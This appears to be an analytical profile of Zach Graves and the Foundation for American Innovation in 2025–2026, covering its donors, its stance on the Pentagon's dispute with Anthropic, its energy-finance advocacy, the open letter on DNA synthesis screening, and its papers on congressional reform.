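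The press covered FAI's growth, though FAI's own summaries of the coverage are flattering. Inc. magazine ran a profile titled "Meet the Rave-Throwing Think Tank Shaping the Tech Right". The Information, a technology news site, listed FAI among important think tanks and noted its plans to cut red tape for data centres and nuclear plants. In his third-quarter letter, Graves described a Politico piece as a "mini-profile" of FAI's influence on AI. By January, FAI was writing that Politico had called it a major force behind the federal government's AI agenda.

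Graves wrote in the year's last letter that "the scrappy outsider phase is over" and that FAI was becoming the centre-right's main vehicle for shaping the country's "techno-industrial future" (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025).

### Donors and independence

As of November 2026, FAI listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the venture capital firm a16z among its corporate supporters and event sponsors. Several of these companies build frontier AI. Its listed philanthropic supporters included Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which fund work on catastrophic risks from AI. The list gives no dates or amounts, and some individual donors are anonymous.

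FAI's gift policy bars donations from foreign governments and from anyone with substantial ties to six countries, including China and Russia. It does not limit how much an American AI company may give or what share of a programme one donor may fund.

Under FAI's open voice policy, staff may hold their own views, speak to the press and disagree with one another in public, and FAI generally takes no positions as an institution. Staff differed in emphasis in 2025. Hammond, for instance, wanted tighter controls on AI chips for China, while Ball told a House committee that the controls on chipmaking equipment cost American companies a lot and did little to slow China. The two views can be reconciled, since Ball was proposing reforms to a different set of controls.

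Copyright is the most awkward case for FAI, because its copyright work often suited AI developers. Tim Hwang, its general counsel, filed a brief in Bartz v. Anthropic asking an appeals court to pause a class action by rightsholders against the company. Earlier in 2025, Graves had written that FAI's argument on copyright was gaining traction, and noted that leading AI companies had made much the same argument to the government. Money may have helped FAI spread a view that its staff already held. Graves had similar views in 2023, when FAI was far smaller, and a dislike of strong copyright is common among people who favour free markets and an open internet.

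There is also evidence that donors don't control FAI's work. In late 2025, FAI's Luke Hogg published a study of American technology companies' dealings with China that included critical scorecards on Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other FAI supporters.

Still, the open voice policy protects people only once they work at FAI. Donors can affect whom Graves hires, which programmes grow and which questions go unfunded, without asking anyone to change what they write. The freedom to disagree also applies only to views "consistent with FAI's work, values, and mission", and FAI does not say who decides which views qualify. In 2020, Graves himself accused think tanks of choosing issues that large companies would pay for. FAI could address much of this concern by publishing how much each AI company gives and which programme the money supports.

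## President and CEO: AI policy and Congress in 2026

On February 27, 2026, Graves and Max Bodach, FAI's executive vice president, published a post criticising the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. It was Graves's most direct intervention in a dispute over frontier AI up to then, though colleagues supplied most of the reasoning.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

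The military was using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon gave the company through February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the ultimatum on February 26.

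The Pentagon threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude on military terms if it held out, by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence. Alternatively, it could designate the company a "supply-chain risk", which would force other government contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their operations.

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *FAI Experts* (2026), Graves and Bodach argued that these threats contradicted each other and that carrying out either would damage American leadership in AI. They relied on long quotations from Dean Ball and Samuel Hammond. Ball asked how the government could treat the same company both like a foreign adversary and as the owner of an asset it urgently needed, and Graves and Bodach wrote that "both cannot be true." Ball added that the Pentagon had freely signed a contract that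 already contained the two restrictions, and that forcing Anthropic to drop them would amount to "quasi-nationalization". Hammond thought the root of the dispute was that neither side trusted the other to behave well.

The two men's summary is in places stronger than the quotations below it. They wrote that the supply-chain designation could be "existential" for Anthropic and the wider industry, but they quoted Ball as saying that it would cost the company a lot of business and make investors sceptical.

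The contradiction is also less clear than they suggested. If the military depends on one supplier for something vital, that supplier's power to withhold it is a risk, and Ball's own observation that the Pentagon had "no backups" supports this. The government later argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. But that is a better reason to find a second supplier than to tell every other contractor to drop the first.

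Graves and Bodach closed by urging both sides to find a way to keep the United States at the frontier of AI, and noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shared their concerns. They did not say what a compromise should contain, or whether Anthropic was right about autonomous weapons and surveillance. They also did not mention that Anthropic and OpenAI both appear on FAI's undated list of supporters.

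The administration went ahead with the designation and began to phase out Anthropic's products across federal agencies. Anthropic sued. Graves reported in his first-quarter letter (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that Tim Hwang and Sam Roland of FAI had filed a brief supporting the company's request for an emergency stay. They argued that Congress had set a fair process for excluding a company from federal contracts on security grounds, and that Anthropic was entitled to it. This argument is narrower than the one in the post, and it holds even if the Pentagon's worry about Anthropic was reasonable.

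The courts have split. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one, accepting the government's argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

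### FAI Action and energy finance

In March FAI launched FAI Action, a legally separate sister organisation for lobbying on energy and AI, with Ian Mair as chief executive. American tax law limits how much a charity such as FAI may lobby, but gives much more freedom to groups like FAI Action, whose donors cannot deduct their gifts. The arrangement also helps because a lobbying group has to support or oppose particular bills, and FAI generally takes no positions as an institution.

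The speakers at FAI Action's launch party reflected the group's interest in energy. One was Representative Josh Harder, who had introduced the FREEDOM Act, a bill to make energy permits more certain. Another was Greg Beard, director of the Department of Energy's Office of Energy Dominance Financing, which guarantees loans for energy projects.

Graves had already praised Beard's office in *How to Unleash American Energy Dominance Financing*, an article he wrote with Jeremy Harrell of ClearPath and Drew Bond of C3 Solutions, two conservative clean-energy groups. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) published it on December 19, 2025, though Graves listed it with FAI's work for the first quarter of 2026. A law enacted in July 2025 had allowed the office to guarantee up to $250 billion in loans through 2028, with the government promising to repay lenders if borrowers could not.

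The three authors argued that some projects the country needs are too risky for private lenders alone. Their main example was nuclear plants, which need a great deal of capital and have uncertain final costs and completion dates. They pointed to the office's support for restarting the Three Mile Island plant and for three geothermal plants in Nevada. They also wanted the money to go to critical minerals, because China has used its control of them against the United States.

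*How to unleash American energy dominance financing*, the full text as C3 republished it in C3 News Magazine, presents AI as a reason to act quickly. It says that America's national laboratories give the country an edge in scientific computing, and that an electricity shortage could waste this advantage. It projects that demand for power will grow by 35 to 50 percent by 2040, but does not say how much of that growth would come from AI. The government presents the scheme in similar terms, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Dominance Financing Program* lists winning "the global AI race" among its aims.

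As evidence that public money works, the authors cited a Commonweal Ventures study, which found that government spending had helped create nearly a quarter of the venture-backed companies that reached a value of $1 billion between 2003 and 2023. But they gave no figures for defaults, which a case for loan guarantees also needs because taxpayers pay for them.

The office has since closed a $26.5 billion loan package for two subsidiaries of Southern Company, a large electricity company, according to the Department of Energy's *Unleashing American Energy Infrastructure & Innovation*. The Foundation for American Innovation lists Southern Company among its corporate supporters. There is no sign that this affected the loan or the article, and the article's support for public investment is consistent with Graves's 2020 essay.

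### The open letter on synthetic DNA

In June Graves helped organise an open letter asking Congress to regulate synthetic DNA. Laboratories can order custom strands of DNA and RNA from companies or buy machines that make them on site. This has sped up vaccine development and basic research, but scientists and governments have worried for more than two decades that someone could use the technology to make a biological weapon. In 2009 synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to develop voluntary safeguards, and many of the largest suppliers already screen their orders.

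The letter, the Foundation for American Innovation's (FAI) *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), came out on June 4. Graves later wrote in his second-quarter letter for FAI that he, Ball and Josh Wentzel, a senior fellow who had joined FAI earlier that year, "led" the screening letter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, names FAI and the Institute for Progress as the organisers. Graves had a post at both. Wentzel had the most direct experience of the subject, having worked on policy options for screening before the letter, and he explained it to Fortune.

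More than 120 people signed, including Amodei, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang of Meta. Other signatories were executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which make synthetic DNA, the Nobel-winning biochemist David Baker, and Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy. Some of the signatories seldom agree about AI, such as Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology* and doubts many of the more dramatic forecasts, and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a prominent critic of the industry. Mair signed for FAI Action.

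The signatories want a law with two requirements:

- **Screening.** Before shipping an order, a supplier would check it for "sequences of concern", meaning stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and verify that the customer is legitimate. Companies that make synthesis machines would have similar duties.
- **Recordkeeping.** Suppliers would keep records of orders and the sequences in them, so that investigators could trace a threat that screening had missed. The signatories expect that people who know their orders are traceable will be less likely to misuse them.

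They also ask states to consider their own rules, modelled on existing federal and industry guidelines so that suppliers do not face conflicting laws.

The signatories write that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures in their own fields. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. But the signatories concede that the evidence on what this means for present threats is "genuinely mixed". Answering questions well is different from doing the work in a laboratory, where practical skill matters and things go wrong. They claim that AI is improving fast and that there is "a real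 possibility" it will erode the knowledge barrier that has kept most bad actors from obtaining biological weapons.

According to Fortune's headline, the chief executives warned that AI was already making bioweapons "too easy" to create. Graves's summary in his second-quarter letter was closer to the text, but he left out the concession.

The signatories also write that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". This helped build a coalition, since Kapoor and Amodei could both support the rule without sharing a forecast for AI. It also strengthens the argument, because the older reasons for screening remain even if AI turns out to give would-be attackers little help.

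The letter is broadly consistent with Graves's position at the Senate forum in 2023, where he supported narrow, well-understood measures. Screening is that kind of measure, since many companies have done it for years.

However, the signatories ask nothing of AI developers. The heads of the leading AI companies, several of which fund FAI, warned of a risk from their own products but proposed a law for a different industry. Synthesis companies also signed the letter, even though the law would regulate them, which answers part of this criticism. Checking orders at the supplier is sensible because a supplier can refuse to make a dangerous sequence whether the customer got help from AI, a textbook or a colleague, but that is no reason for AI companies to do less themselves.

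### Objections and the state of the bill

Opponents of mandatory screening say that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective, and that the costs could burden smaller companies, according to Quartz, citing The Wall Street Journal. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who chairs the consortium's board, told Wired that any company able to make DNA should understand what it is making and for whom. That is a good reason to screen, but it doesn't resolve the concerns about subjectivity or cost.

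A shared government standard would partly answer the first, because suppliers would not each have to make difficult judgements alone, though officials would still have to make them. On costs, Hopkins (2026), of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, recommends in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* expanding the industry of independent screening firms, which might let a small supplier buy the service instead of building its own. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the companies they are meant to control. Large suppliers that already screen would gain from a law that raises their competitors' costs. This is a reason to be careful about who writes the details, but it does not make the law a bad idea.

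CSIS points out that screening for known threats may miss new ones designed with AI, and recommends several layers of protection, including safeguards in the AI models themselves. American law has limited reach over foreign suppliers, although Hopkins thinks companies abroad may adopt screening to sell to the American market.

The main bill in June was the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) had introduced in February. It would require suppliers to screen orders and customers, with exemptions for clearly harmless products. In Fortune, Wentzel called the goal "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial." The goal was bipartisan and concrete, but Congress had not passed a screening law by mid-November.

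The White House acted first, issuing a policy on November 5 for anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these recipients will have to buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

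This covers much of what the June signatories asked for, but only where federal money is involved, so it excludes privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A later administration could also change it. The White House was acting on an executive order whose deadline had passed 15 months earlier, so the letter did not start the process.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to close the gap by combining two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. It hopes this will happen early in the 120th Congress, which begins in January 2027. The signatories had asked Congress to act "this session". Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

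### Graves on regulating AI

The DNA letter is the clearest statement on catastrophic risk from AI that Graves has signed, but it is a joint letter. He seems to have written little under his own name about that risk or about how the government should regulate frontier AI. In early 2026 he spoke with Ball and Hammond at the Ashby Workshops, an invitation-only conference on the future of AI, but reported only that they had taken part.

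In his second-quarter letter, Graves counted as progress an executive order creating a voluntary national security review, in which AI developers may share their most capable models with the government up to 30 days before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing, and Graves wrote that it reflected the case Ball had made. He also welcomed new testing agreements between the Commerce Department and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, again crediting Ball's arguments. In the same letter he announced Frontier Legal Defense, a project under Hwang to protect AI and other new technologies from "government overreach and novel legal threats".

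Together, these suggest that Graves prefers voluntary testing to licensing and worries about governments going too far. But a letter to supporters about colleagues' successes is a poor guide to his own views. He does not say, for example, what the government should do if a company refuses to share a model or if a test finds a serious danger.

According to the letter, Ball, the colleague Graves credited most often, was joining OpenAI as head of strategic futures and would remain at FAI as a non-resident senior fellow. Hammond had become FAI's director of AI policy as well as its chief economist. FAI's ties to Anthropic had also grown. Its experts were one of three outside groups helping the company review how its models handle free expression and political conversations.

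FAI also continued to train people. Its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship was in its third round, again with 20 fellows. With the Center for a New American Security and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, FAI had also started the AI Policy Leadership Network, which was open to non-conservatives and brought together almost 40 people from Congress, the executive branch, think tanks and industry.

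### The October papers on Congress

In October Graves returned to his oldest subject, Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation lists two new papers on it under his name, neither with AI in the title: *Fact Sheet on the Office of Technology Assessment*, published on October 21, and *Renovating the People's House: Rules Reforms for the 120th Congress*.

The House adopts its rules anew at the start of each Congress, so the months before January are the time to propose changes. The rules paper continues a series that began about a decade ago. For the 119th Congress, the Foundation for American Innovation published the previous edition, *Renovating the People's House*, with the American Governance Institute, where Daniel Schuman now works. It offered representatives ways to "empower themselves".

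The fact sheet also has a predecessor, a one-page summary of OTA that Graves and Schuman (2019) published in *Fact Sheet* on September 29, 2019, exactly 24 years after the office closed.

In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, offered members a rival proposal, a bill to write GAO's science and technology team into law. Its *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) presents the team as an unbiased source of analysis for every office and committee in Congress. Such a law could be a step towards the independence Graves had wanted for the team in 2020, though OTA's statute did not prevent its closure.

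GAO may also be a less secure place for this work than it was in 2020. Dan Lips and Soren Dayton of FAI wrote early in 2026 that the agency was losing impact and facing growing political opposition while it waited for a new head.

Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* also connects OTA to AI, citing Graves's 2018 study for the idea of rebuilding the office. Kevin Kosar, who co-wrote the study, told Transformer that legislators need a broker who can help them see "what they're not being told". The need for a broker is greater for AI than for most subjects because the companies that build the leading models know far more about them than anyone else does.

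Some of Graves's colleagues doubt that a lack of expertise is Congress's main problem. In *Rebuilding Congress from Within*, published in early 2026, Dayton and James Wallner argued that Congress works badly mostly because of how it organises itself, and that factions could help spread power more widely. Graves and Schuman had accepted part of this argument in 2020. If Dayton and Wallner are right, a revived OTA could give Congress excellent advice on AI and still change very little. The House rules would then be the more important of Graves's two October subjects.
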